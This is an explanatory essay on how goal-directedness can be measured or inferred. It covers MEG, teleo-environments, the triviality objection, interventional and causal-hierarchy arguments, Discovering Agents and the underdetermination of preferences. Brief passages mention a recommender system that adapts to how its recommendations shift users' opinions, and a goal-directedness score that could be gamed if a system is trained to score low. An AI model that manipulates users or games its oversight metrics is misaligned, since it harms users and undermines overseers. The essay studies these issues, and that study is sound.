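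Another experiment tested policies that usually take the best action but sometimes act at random. When a policy acted at random a tenth of the time, the score for the true utility function was only 2.4. This is probably because, under MEG's model, an agent makes serious mistakes much less often than minor ones, whereas these policies are as likely to step off the cliff as to waste a move. The error model of Orseau and colleagues treats all mistakes alike, so it would fit such a policy perfectly. Attributing a goal therefore also requires a model of the mistakes a system with that goal would make.

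Recorded trajectories can replace knowledge of the policy in the formula for MEG, but the observer must still know the environment to work out what other policies would have achieved. MacDermott and colleagues say that one can't compute MEG from observational data alone. The score applies only to the circumstances in which the system operates. Two policies that differ only in their first move can have very different scores if that move takes them to different parts of the environment.

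Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, consider how many goals fit a policy instead of how well the best one fits. They compare two ways of drawing a policy. One is to pick any policy at random, and the other is to pick a random reward function and then a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The goal-directedness of a policy is the ratio of its probabilities:

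G(π) = P(π | random reward function) / P(π | random policy)

They estimate the ratio by training a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of policy. In small environments with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state. Policies with a high score did this less often and tended to reach more states.

They also trained versions of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on all the tokens in each text, or on only one or ten of them, as an analogy for frequent and rare rewards. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity for one set of mathematical problems could also tell the versions apart on another set. This is evidence that the training left a recognisable trace, but it is far from showing that the trace is a goal.

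### Teleo-environments

McGregor and colleagues attribute goals and beliefs together. In their account, a theorist who knows the system's whole policy describes the system using a "teleo-environment", an imagined environment that receives the system's actions and returns sensor readings. At each step, the teleo-environment also signals success or no success, but the system can't see this signal. The attributed goal is for success to occur at least once. A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy makes achieving this goal more probable. If the system's policy is optimal, the theorist may say that the system behaves as if it believed it was in that environment and wanted to succeed there. The attribution doesn't depend on the real environment, so the attributed beliefs need not match it at all.

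In this framework, a system's goal can affect the beliefs attributed to it. Suppose the goal is to succeed at least once, and the system's first step succeeds with probability 0.9, but the system can't tell whether it did. After a success, action A would bring a second success. After a failure, only action B would bring a first. Choosing B guarantees at least one success, while choosing A leaves the probability at 0.9. An optimal system therefore chooses B, as if it were sure that it had failed, even though it has probably succeeded. McGregor and colleagues call the corresponding rule for updating beliefs value-laden filtering. The attributed beliefs depend on what the system has sensed and on the assumption that it hasn't succeeded yet. An observer who inferred the beliefs from the actions alone might conclude that the system underestimates its chance of success.

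McGregor and colleagues also prove that every deterministic policy is the only optimal policy for some teleo-environment, because one can always imagine an environment in which any other action immediately and permanently rules out success. This includes the policy of the toy that replays a mouse's path, which can be interpreted as believing that a single wrong turn would make success impossible. A policy with a random element can be optimal but never the only optimal one, unless one compares it only with policies that share some limitation, such as a lack of memory. McGregor and colleagues call this result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and point out that it challenges methods like that of Orseau and colleagues, which look for something special in the behaviour of agents.

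The four approaches need different things besides a record of what happened:

| Approach | What the observer must add | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | A model of the environment, a list of goals, a model of errors, and priors over goals and devices | The probability that the system is an agent |
| MacDermott and colleagues | A causal model or the ability to run other policies, and a utility function, a class of them or target variables | A score from zero upwards |
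| Xu and Rivera | The whole policy, a way of drawing reward functions at random, and labelled examples for the classifier | A ratio of probabilities |
| McGregor and colleagues | The whole policy, including responses to inputs that never occur | Every combination of goal and beliefs that fits |

### The triviality objection

The theorem about deterministic policies is a precise form of an old worry about explaining behaviour by utility functions. The argument runs as follows:

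1. For any behaviour at all, some utility function is highest when the system behaves in exactly that way. For example, it could be 1 for that behaviour and 0 for everything else.
2. Every system therefore maximises some utility function.
3. A property that every system has can't distinguish systems with goals from systems without them.
4. So the discovery that a system maximises some utility function is no evidence that it has a goal.

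I think this argument succeeds against its target. But a defender of the intentional stance doesn't have to claim that fitting some utility function is enough. Dennett required that the goal help with prediction, and the utility function in the first premise doesn't help, because nobody can write it down without already knowing what the system will do.

There are several ways to turn this reply into a rule. One is to give complicated utility functions a low prior probability, since a goal that just lists the system's actions will usually be complicated. Another is to restrict the class of goals. MacDermott and colleagues let the observer leave the system's own actions out of the target variables, because any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for a goal about its own actions. For this reason, they remark that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text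 it produces would not be very informative. A third way is to compare the goal's predictions with a baseline, such as random guessing or a mechanical description.

The goal "stay here" perfectly predicts a rock's behaviour. Penalising complexity works against elaborate goals invented to fit elaborate behaviour, but it doesn't help here because few goals are simpler than this one. Excluding actions from the goal doesn't help much either, because there is little difference between the action of staying still and the outcome of remaining in the same place.

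Whether a random baseline excludes the rock depends on how the observer describes it. If the rock has only one option, then n is 1, the highest possible MEG is ln 1 = 0, and the rock has no measurable goal. But if the observer describes a rock on a hillside as having three options at each step, moving uphill, moving downhill or staying put, the result changes. The rock always moves downhill, as a utility function that rewards lower ground would predict, so it gets the highest possible score of ln 3 for every step. Similarly, a ball in a bowl that always moves towards the centre scores as well as a mouse that always finds the cheese. Almost any physical law can predict behaviour better than random guessing.

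A mechanical baseline is stronger, because Newton's laws predict the stone's speed as well as its direction, while the goal of reaching low ground predicts only the direction. But this comparison still depends on the list of goals. In the grid of Orseau and colleagues, a triangle that pushes against the wall above it for 25 steps behaves much like a rock. If the only possible goals are the four balloons, the triangle is overwhelmingly likely to be a device, because pushing against a wall never brings a balloon nearer. If "stay in this square" is added as a fifth goal, the triangle is more likely to be an agent. By their formulas, the path then has probability 1/3,276 if the triangle is a device and about 1/130 if it is an agent, so the odds are 25 to 1 in favor of an agent.

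Xu and Rivera's ratio does better because it considers all possible goals. Suppose a rock could get from any place to any other, and its reward depends only on where it is. Staying put wherever it starts is then optimal only if all places are equally good, which is true for almost no random reward function. The rock therefore gets a low score even though one simple goal fits it perfectly. But calculating the ratio requires the rock's whole policy, including what it would do in places it has never been. *Discovering Agents* also considers what would happen in other circumstances. It gives the example of a rock that happens to be the best size for reducing the flow through a pipe but would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

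### Separate measures for separate features

Alignment researchers have also tried scoring each possible goal on several features instead of using a single number. One feature is how often the system reaches the goal across many environments and starting points, corrected for how often random behaviour would reach it. Others are how many steps the system takes compared with the fewest possible, and how closely its actions match those of a policy trained for that goal. A simple mechanical model of the system can serve as a competing explanation. To exclude trivial goals, the shortest program that specifies the goal must be shorter than the shortest program that produces the behaviour.

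This last condition excludes the rock, since almost nothing is simpler than staying still. It may also exclude the thermostat, whose rule is about as short as its goal. For programs this short, the answer can also depend on the programming language, because the length of the shortest program can differ between languages by up to a constant.

More generally, a measure built from plausible formulas can give different results for the same behaviour and the same goal. Suppose the best available action has a value of 2, the system takes one with a value of 1, and the formula calculates deviation from the goal by dividing the loss by the best value. The deviation is (2 − 1)/2, or 50%. Adding 8 to every action's value leaves all preferences unchanged, but the deviation becomes (10 − 9)/10, or 10%. At least one of these percentages is therefore wrong as a measure of how well the goal explains the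 behaviour.

Repairing this formula would not solve the whole problem, because many other formulas would express the same intuition equally well but give different scores in unusual cases. Until some argument singles out one of them, such scores are proxies for goal-directedness. A proxy may be good enough for comparing ordinary systems, but it is likely to fail if developers train a system to get a low score. MEG avoids the fault in the example, since adding a constant to its utility function changes nothing, but its result depends on the choice of variables, so analysts who choose different variables can still disagree.

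### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively, because such a measure indicates only how well a formal model fits the system it describes. Several goals can predict the same behaviour equally well, and Dennett's approach gives no reason to call one of them the real goal. They argue that anyone who attributes goals because doing so is useful, and then claims to have measured one, reintroduces the underlying property that the approach was supposed to avoid.

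Rajcic and Søgaard's examples against MEG vary in strength. In one, the corridor contains no cheese, so every policy is equally good at getting it and wandering at random is optimal. They say this shows the definition is too permissive, because any system would be goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. In another, a stone that can't move replaces the mouse. But MEG is zero in both cases. They object that zero is also the highest possible score when there is no cheese, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. This is true, but it isn't a problem for MEG, because all the behaviours score zero.

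A third example replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If utility depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the black hole, both directions have the same expected utility and the score is again zero. Rajcic and Søgaard think the result depends on what it means to affect the utility function, but MacDermott and colleagues' proof for unaffected utility functions relies only on every policy having the same expected utility.

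The empty corridor raises a more serious problem, because a mouse that badly wants cheese gets the same score there as a mouse with no interest in it. MEG therefore can't distinguish lacking a goal from lacking the means to achieve it. MacDermott and colleagues accept something close to this when they say that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. But if a mouse can have a goal without its behaviour giving any evidence of it, having a goal isn't the same as being predictable from one, at least in that corridor. A follower of Dennett would have to say that the goal is useful for predicting what the mouse would do elsewhere.

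Rajcic and Søgaard also describe two mice that can smell the cheese and watch each other. What each mouse should do depends on what the other will do, so the causal graph contains a loop, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable as the number of decisions grows. This is a good reason to doubt that MEG will work for groups of AI systems, but not to think that goals depend on the observer, because plenty of objective quantities are hard to calculate. The difficulty may also be smaller than it seems. If the mice move at the same moment, neither can react to the other's current move, and a graph with separate variables for each moment has no loop. An observer who knows how the second mouse behaves can also treat that mouse as part of the first mouse's environment.

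Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system would not help, because very different mechanisms can pursue the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they take this as evidence that goals are not directly encoded. But the weights determine everything these networks do, so someone could run a network on examples of both tasks and see which it performs well, unless it solves both. The classifier's failure therefore doesn't show that the weights lack this information.

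Their best argument is still about how finely to describe a goal, for example whether a player aims to win a tennis match or to win it quickly. For any goal, one can add a condition that the system has always happened to meet. Some of the longer descriptions would predict different behaviour in new circumstances, but one can always add another condition.

A realist, someone who thinks that having a goal is a fact about the system, can answer part of this by comparing goals to speed. A car's speed depends on the frame of reference, but within a given frame it is not a matter of opinion. Likewise, everyone who accepts the causal graph and the utility function will find that the mouse scores 0.19. The comparison is imperfect because physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, while there is no general rule for converting a score for one set of variables into a score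 for another. The theorem about means and ends gives only an inequality between the scores for some pairs of targets.

A realist can also hold that goal-directedness is distinct from whatever explains it. Rajcic and Søgaard cite Hill and colleagues, who studied markers such as the one that triggers clotting, for this view. If it is right, a goal's usefulness for prediction is evidence of goal-directedness but doesn't constitute it. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves propose treating goal-directedness as prior to its role in explanation, and studying it by simulating many interacting agents and watching for features such as persistence. But persistence is always towards something, and Lee and McShea had to specify the goal's position before they could measure persistence. An observer of a simulation therefore still has to choose the goal.

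Some apparent choices by the observer are questions of fact. The toy that always turns left scored 0.19 or 0.69, depending on whether the causal graph made the cheese's position available to it. The record wasn't enough to determine which graph was right, but whether the toy has a sensor that responds to cheese is a fact about the toy, not the observer.

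## What interventions reveal that observation cannot

Most of the theories described so far depend at some point on events that never happened. Sommerhoff's directive correlation requires the right response to circumstances that did not arise, and a basin of attraction includes states that the system may never enter. This suggests a general argument against detecting goals from correlations alone:

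1. If a system is goal-directed, it would behave in certain ways if its circumstances were different, and a system without a goal would not.
2. Two systems that differ in how they would behave can have the same joint distribution, and even the same record of events.
3. A method whose only input is the distribution or the record must return the same answer for both systems.
4. Therefore no such method can always tell whether a system is goal-directed.

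The third step is obvious, so the argument depends on the first two. Its conclusion is only that a method relying solely on correlations will sometimes be wrong. Correlations may still be evidence of a goal, even strong evidence.

### Three systems with the same record

As in Kennaway's controller, let P be the sum of an output O and a disturbance D. At every step D is −1, 0 or 1, with equal probability. Each of these systems keeps P at zero:

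- The compensator: the environment chooses D at random, and a device measures D and sets O to −D.
- The reversed system: the device chooses O at random, and something in the environment measures O and sets D to −O.
- The scripted system: someone has written out a list of random numbers. One machine sets D to each number in turn, while another reads the same list and sets O to the opposite number.

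In all three cases, D and O are always equal and opposite, each pair of values occurs a third of the time, and P never changes, so the joint distributions are identical. If the random numbers happen to match, the records also match line by line.

An experimenter sets D to 1 by hand, overriding whatever normally determines it. The compensator measures the new value and sets O to −1, which keeps P at zero. In the reversed system, the device still sets O at random, so P is 0, 1 or 2. The same happens in the scripted system, because the machine that sets O still follows its list. Setting O by hand instead distinguishes the reversed system from the scripted one.

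| System | P in the record | P if someone sets D to 1 | P if someone sets O to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensator | 0 | 0 | 0, 1 or 2 |
| Reversed | 0 | 0, 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Scripted | 0 | 0, 1 or 2 | 0, 1 or 2 |

This proves the second premise. It also shows that an observer can be wrong about where a goal is. If anything in the reversed system is holding P at zero, it is in the environment, yet the record looks the same as if the device were doing it.

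The compensator is arguably a poor example of a goal-seeker because it never senses P. Like the furnace wired to an outdoor thermometer, it would let P drift in response to a disturbance it couldn't measure. But a feedback device that senses P and corrects every deviation before the next log entry would produce the same record.

### What the order of events adds

Real devices take time to respond. Suppose D changes slowly and the compensator acts one step late, so that O(t) = −D(t−1). P is then no longer exactly zero. The previous value of D predicts O perfectly, but the previous value of O does not predict D perfectly. If effects never come before their causes, this asymmetry rules out the reversed system.

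A lag between D and O doesn't exclude the scripted system. If the machine that sets O reads the script one line behind the machine that sets D, the record matches the slow compensator's in every detail, including the lag. A barometer likewise falls before a storm without causing it.

A long record doesn't by itself rule out a script, however contrived one may seem. If D depends on dice that somebody throws during the run, a list written beforehand has about one chance in 3.5 billion of matching 20 throws, assuming nothing connected the dice to the list. The observer can't check that assumption from the values of D alone, because it concerns how those values came about.

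### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that the difficulty is general. They start from a structural causal model, which has background variables with a probability distribution, and a function for each remaining variable that calculates its value from its direct causes and the background. Such a model answers questions on three layers, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl called seeing, doing and imagining:

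- Seeing: if the furnace is running hard, how cold is it likely to be outside?
- Doing: if someone forces the furnace to run, how warm will the room get?
- Imagining: the furnace ran last night and the pipes did not freeze. Would they have frozen if it had been off?

For a given causal model, a layer "collapses" to a lower one if every model that agrees with the given model on the lower layer also agrees with it on the higher one. According to the causal hierarchy theorem, this almost never happens. In the formal version that *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates, the exceptions have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from a smooth distribution has probability zero of being one. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) makes a stronger claim about the step from observation to intervention, which is that the observational distribution never determines all the interventional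 ones.

The scripted system shows how to build a rival model for any record. In the rival, a hidden variable determines the values of all the other variables at once, matching the joint distribution in the record, but setting one of these other variables never changes another. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) treats models that share a history but differ under intervention as a finite, deterministic case of the same underdetermination.

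*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of models in which a fixed number of bits is enough to answer every observational question, however many variables there are, while the number needed to answer the interventional questions grows with the square of the number of variables. At least in these worst cases, even an infinite observational record would not close the gap.

The theorem alone does not establish the second premise of the argument about goals. It implies that some question about interventions remains open, but that question might be about the ice on the pond. The three systems are needed to show that the open question can be whether P would stay at zero.

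### What assumptions can recover

Bareinboim and colleagues quote the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan "no causes-in, no causes-out", which means that causal conclusions require causal assumptions. Much of their chapter is about how much can be concluded from a few such assumptions. An investigator who knows the causal graph, but not the functions relating its variables, can sometimes use a set of rules called do-calculus to answer a question about an intervention from observational data. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, also write that causal inference needs assumptions beyond those for studying associations.

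Ordinary assumptions can be enough to identify the compensator without intervening. Let D be the effect of the weather on a room and O the effect of the furnace. A furnace can't change the weather, which excludes the reversed system. If nobody programmed the furnace from a forecast, and nothing else connects its timing to the weather, the scripted system is excluded too, leaving only the compensator. The argument against correlations therefore doesn't undermine every goal attribution based on observation.

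Natural experiments rely on similar knowledge. If a child leaves a window open on a cold night for reasons unrelated to the furnace, the observer can treat the disturbance as an experimental intervention. But if the child opened the window because the room was too hot, the disturbance depends on the furnace's output, and the observer has only ordinary observational data.

Observation can also reduce the number of experiments needed to find a cause's effects. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) groups together the states of a cause that predict the same outcomes. It proves that, except in a measure-zero set of cases, states in the same group also have the same effect when an experimenter sets them. If a hundred thermometer readings fall into four groups, four experiments are nearly always enough to find the effects of all hundred.

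The compensator is one of the exceptions. In its record P is zero whatever the value of O, so all the values of O belong to one group. An experimenter who trusted the theorem would conclude that they all have the same effect on P, but setting O to 1 has a different effect from setting it to −1. The exceptions have measure zero, but that is little reassurance when somebody has built the system so that effects cancel.

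### Agents as systems that adapt

The experiments above change a system's circumstances. In *Discovering Agents*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2022) propose changing the consequences of its actions instead. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if the same actions had different effects. For example, a firm that sets its prices to make a profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

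The main example in "Discovering Agents" is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. Its final position is X. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise, and the mouse's utility U is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

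| p | q | Chance of cheese going right | Chance of cheese going left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |

Kenton and colleagues represent this adaptation in a causal graph by giving every ordinary variable a partner, called its mechanism variable, that determines how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of X is the slipperiness p, that of U is the cheese probability q, and that of D is the mouse's decision rule. When trials are repeated, an intervention on a mechanism lasts through all of them, so the mouse can learn about it, whereas an intervention on an ordinary variable affects one trial after the learning is over, when the mouse does not expect it.

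The method then works as follows:

1. Take any two variables and hold all the others fixed. Change one and see whether the other changes. If it ever does, draw an arrow to it from the variable that was changed. For the mouse, this gives arrows from D to X, from X to U, and from each mechanism to its own variable. It also gives arrows from p to the decision rule and from q to the decision rule, because changing either can make the mouse switch sides.
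2. For each arrow between mechanisms, check whether the response continues when the variable whose mechanism the experimenter is changing no longer affects anything further on. The response to q continues, since nothing depends on U. The response to p does not. If the mouse's position makes no difference to whether it gets cheese, it has no reason to care about the ice.
3. Check also whether the response stops when the responding variable no longer affects anything. If the mouse's choice has no influence on where it ends up, it stops adjusting its rule to q. An arrow that passes both checks is "terminal".
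4. Label a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism, and as a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

The experiment shows that the mouse chooses D in order to affect U, and that X is only a means. Because the experimenter breaks the link between X and U, this method can separate a final goal from a means that screens it off, which MEG could not do. Similarly, suppose a man keeps his house at 20 degrees and owns a goldfish. To test whether he heats the house for the fish, an experimenter could give the tank its own heater, make sure he knows about it, and see whether he still adjusts the furnace when the house gets draughty.

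Kenton and colleagues use the same idea to find influence that designers may have overlooked. One proposal was for a content-recommendation system to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would have no incentive to change those opinions. But if developers fit the model to past users' clicks, its predictions depend on how people's opinions shift in response to content, and so does the system's policy. The system then adapts to how its recommendations influence people, which Kenton and colleagues count as goal-directed influence.

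### What the method assumes

The method provably returns the right answer if several assumptions hold. Agents must respond optimally to every change in a mechanism, and must not switch between equally good rules without a reason. The experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way. The theorem also assumes that each agent's decisions and utilities form a separate cluster. When a person and a robot share one utility, the algorithm merges them into a single agent.

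MacDermott and colleagues object that nothing in the method determines which variables are mechanisms. In their example of a mouse in a corridor, the side the cheese is on can be treated as an ordinary variable that the mouse smells, or as a mechanism that fixes whether going left brings cheese. The causal structure is the same either way, but the algorithm finds an agent only if the analyst has labelled the cheese's location a mechanism. This is a serious objection because the analyst's labels then decide much of what the method was supposed to discover.

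They also object to the yes-or-no verdict. The algorithm draws an arrow if a response changes in even one setting, so a mouse that responds to one change in a thousand gets the same verdict as one that responds to all of them.

The number of comparisons the algorithm needs can also grow quickly with the number of variables. The mouse example has six variables, counting mechanisms. If each had only two values, the first step could take 480 comparisons, and with 20 such variables it could take about 100 million. Kenton and colleagues mention faster procedures, but these usually require further assumptions. The result also depends on which variables the analyst includes. Without the cheese in the model, the algorithm would identify the mouse's position as its goal.

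They leave open when someone could discover agents from observational data. One clue might come from comparing environments. The relation between altitude and air temperature is much the same in every country because it follows from physical law, while an agent's decision rule changes wherever its actions have different consequences. An observer with records from many places could therefore look for rules that vary with consequences. But this is another correlation, and rules set in advance could also produce it. If a manufacturer matched each thermostat to the local furnaces before shipping it, the thermostats' rules would vary in the same way, although no single thermostat would adapt to anything.

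### Goal-seekers that cannot adapt

By this definition an ordinary thermostat is not an agent. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps switching it on whenever the room is cold, and the room gets colder. Kennaway's integrating controller fails in the same way. If its output subtracts from P instead of adding to it, then while D is constant

dP/dt = k(P − R)

and any error grows exponentially. A person whose plumber has swapped the taps, by contrast, gets one cold shower and then turns the other tap.

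The algorithm's check in step 3 should exclude the thermostat even if an analyst labels draughtiness a mechanism. Under that label, the thermostat seems to adapt, because leaving the windows open all winter changes how much a given amount of heat warms the room, and the thermostat responds by calling for more heat. But after someone disconnects the furnace, the thermostat still calls for more heat in a draughty house than in a snug one, while an agent who knew about the disconnection would stop adjusting.

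Kenton and colleagues offer another way to count the thermostat as an agent, which is to include its designers. The designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the altered heater, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. The same goes for AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy usually isn't, because it has stopped learning. Kenton and colleagues think this shows that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

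That may be true of where goals come from, but it is a poor guide to which systems have them. A rock that happens to fit a pipe becomes part of an agent if a plumber picked it for its size, but it seems better to say that only the plumber has a goal. This is harder to say of a homing torpedo, which can chase a ship its designers never heard of.

The torpedo adapts when its circumstances change, but not when the consequences of its actions change. If someone reverses its rudder, it steers away from the ship. The argument's first premise requires only that a goal-directed system would behave differently in some circumstances, so the torpedo satisfies it. *Discovering Agents* defines agents more strictly, requiring that they adapt when their actions have different consequences. One can reject that definition as too strict for goal-directedness and still accept the premise.

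A different example casts doubt on the premise itself. A mouse is walking towards its cheese, and an experimenter is ready to seize the mouse as soon as the cheese moves. This mouse would not follow the cheese if it moved, yet it is walking towards the cheese for the same reason as any other mouse. The natural reply is that it would follow the cheese if the experimenter left it alone. But the premise then needs an account of what counts as leaving a system alone, and Tugby's worry about circularity applies to that account. One could instead hold that the goal consists in something inside the mouse. The premise would then be false as stated, but the conclusion would still hold, because a record of the positions of the mouse and the cheese also leaves out what is inside the mouse.

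One can also reject the premise and define goal-directedness as a pattern in what actually happens. Samengo's criterion, a fall in entropy, does this. Once the variables are chosen, whether a system is goal-directed depends by definition only on the observed record, and the scripted system is as goal-directed as the compensator. Kagan and colleagues warn that if people infer agency only from outward behaviour, behaviour becomes the marker of agency, and mimicry counts as the real thing. Calling a system goal-directed in this sense would also do little to help someone predict what will happen to P when D changes.

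### Does an intervention presuppose an agent?

Defining goals through interventions can look circular. An intervention is something that somebody does, so using interventions to define agents seems to presuppose agents.

Rovelli (2022) gives the objection some support in *How causation is rooted into thermodynamics*. He points out that the elementary laws of physics describe correlations without distinguishing past from future or referring to causes. Causes appear when someone mentally separates a system from whatever is acting on it, ignores the dynamics of that other thing, and treats its action as free. He concludes that causation belongs largely to the perspective of deliberating agents.

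But his own account avoids this circularity, because whatever intervenes need not deliberate or want anything. In his example, a meteorite on the Moon can intervene. The definition of a goal therefore presupposes agents only in a sense broad enough to include meteorites. Deliberation explains why people care about causes, which they can use to bring things about, but it is not part of what an intervention is.

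Rovelli also explains why interventions change the future and not the past. Suppose a stone falls into a pond and rings spread out. If the stone had not fallen, the laws of mechanics would allow a history with the same past and no rings, but also one with the same rings, produced by some elaborate earlier motion of the water. People dismiss the second history because water settles over time and doesn't form rings on its own. The direction of causation thus comes from the increase of entropy. At thermal equilibrium, a stone would have no more energy than a typical molecule, and its fall would leave no detectable trace. If goals depend on interventions, they could not exist in a world at equilibrium.

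Part of the objection remains, because setting D by hand distinguishes the compensator from the scripted system only if the experimenter's choices are independent of the script. Someone who unknowingly took the values of D from the script would see P stay at zero in both systems. Treating an action as free, in Rovelli's sense, means assuming that this hasn't happened. Choosing the values by throwing dice makes the assumption very safe, but the experiment's results can't confirm it.

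### Criteria proposed since 2025

Recent work tends to use interventions as one ingredient among several. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, criticise accounts of agency that don't specify which interventions would support or undermine the attribution. They separate four properties that other writers often run together:

- Autonomy: the system regenerates, from within, the structures that keep it going.
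- Goal-directedness: it tends to maintain the conditions for its own viability.
- Agency: it adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in anticipation of possible futures.
- Open-endedness: it can change what counts as viable for it.

On this account, returning to a preferred state is not enough for agency. A flame, a thermostat and a cell can all do this, but the thermostat's standard of success comes from its user, while the cell's comes from its own organisation. The account treats goal-directedness as less demanding than agency, which allows for organisms that pursue something without anticipating anything. But because it ties goals to viability, it doesn't count the homing torpedo as goal-directed, and neither does Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory.

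Other tests try to push a system off its goal. The compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the Functional Intentionality Test, which Chiappetta and Mahari based on American case law and philosophical writing about intent. Its "purpose" score runs from 0, for a purely reactive system, to 4, for one that sustains self-directed agency across contexts. Evaluators check whether the system's goal stays stable when instructions are ambiguous, whether the system resists attempts to redirect it, and whether its actions remain consistent over several exchanges.

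A graded score avoids one of the complaints about *Discovering Agents*, but resistance to redirection is an ambiguous sign of goal-directedness. A toy that replays recorded moves resists perfectly because nothing anyone does changes its path. A system whose goal is to follow its user's latest instruction would look unstable because it pursues that goal well. The test also needs to include cases where changing course would serve the supposed goal, to see whether the system then changes course.

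*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests for a stored goal, and a thermostat's dial is an easy case. Turning the dial from 20 to 18 changes the temperature the room returns to, but heating or cooling the room away from 18 doesn't move the dial. The compensator has no such part, although it passes the test of setting D by hand. In a system without a labelled dial, the experimenter has to find the stored goal before intervening on it.

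MacDermott and colleagues suggest calculating MEG on the distributions that interventions produce, but they leave this to future work. Suppose a lamp always stands beside the cheese, and the mouse always goes to the cheese. "Get the cheese" and "reach the lamp" then predict the mouse's behaviour equally well, and each scores 0.69 nats. If an experimenter puts the lamp on a random side in every trial, the cheese score stays at 0.69 and the lamp score falls to zero. This method can distinguish only between goals that the experimenter thinks to separate.

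## Which goal a trained or evolved network has

Testing a system's behavior in every possible circumstance would reveal its whole policy and let an experimenter predict everything it does, but might not reveal its goal. A policy comes from a goal together with a way of choosing actions, and different combinations can produce the same policy. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be a bad player trying to win or a good player trying to lose.

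### One policy, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) made this problem precise in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

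Knowing the policy doesn't rule out a single reward function, because for any R one can define a planner that returns π whatever the reward. For example, a thermostat that heats when the room is cold and stays off when it is warm is compatible with all of these pairs:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Returns the same policy for every reward function | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for heating when cold or staying off when warm, otherwise 0 |
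| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for heating when cold or staying off when warm, otherwise 0 |
| Makes the total reward over time as high as it can | 1 whenever the room is near 20 degrees, otherwise 0 |
| Makes the total reward over time as low as it can | −1 whenever the room is near 20 degrees, otherwise 0 |

Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like the first three degenerate. The second uses the same kind of reward as the triviality objection, one for doing exactly what the system does. The fourth is the pair most people would intend. The fifth reverses both the planner and the reward of the fourth, so the reversals cancel.

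One might hope that the intended pair is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair, and argue that this doesn't help:

1. A program for any compatible pair becomes a program for the policy if one adds a short instruction to apply p to R. The policy therefore can't be much more complex than the simplest compatible pair.
2. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs.
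3. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be.
4. Reversing the signs of a planner and its reward also takes only a short instruction, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the intended one.

They think the intended pair for a person is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of a person's planner would include the size of each such effect. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and it doesn't apply to a thermostat, whose intended pair is short. But the fourth step doesn't depend on this conjecture.

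The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Someone could design a language in which the intended pair has the shortest program, but they would first have to know which pair that is. Other measures of simplicity don't help much. Penalising slow programs does little to exclude the second pair. That pair runs the policy once for each available action, but a slightly longer planner can recognise this kind of reward function and run the policy only once. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the three degenerate pairs, but it doesn't exclude a combination that divides the states into two groups and uses a different degenerate pair in each.

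### Assumptions that restore an answer

Researchers who infer goals from behaviour already knew of two ambiguities. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, which is harmless. Two reward functions can also recommend the same actions in every environment observed so far, but observing behaviour in new environments can distinguish between them. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe is worse, because it remains even when the full policy, which covers every environment, is known.

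Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as approximately rational behaviour or which rewards are likely, and can't get these from observation. They call these normative assumptions. The most common one is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often than worse ones. This excludes planners that ignore the reward or minimise it. But an observer who assumes it will misread people who make the same mistake repeatedly. For example, someone who always underestimates how long a job will take will appear to want to be late. Other researchers assume a particular bias, such as giving too little weight to the future, and infer its strength along with the preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann think people must share some normative assumptions, because they often agree about what others want.

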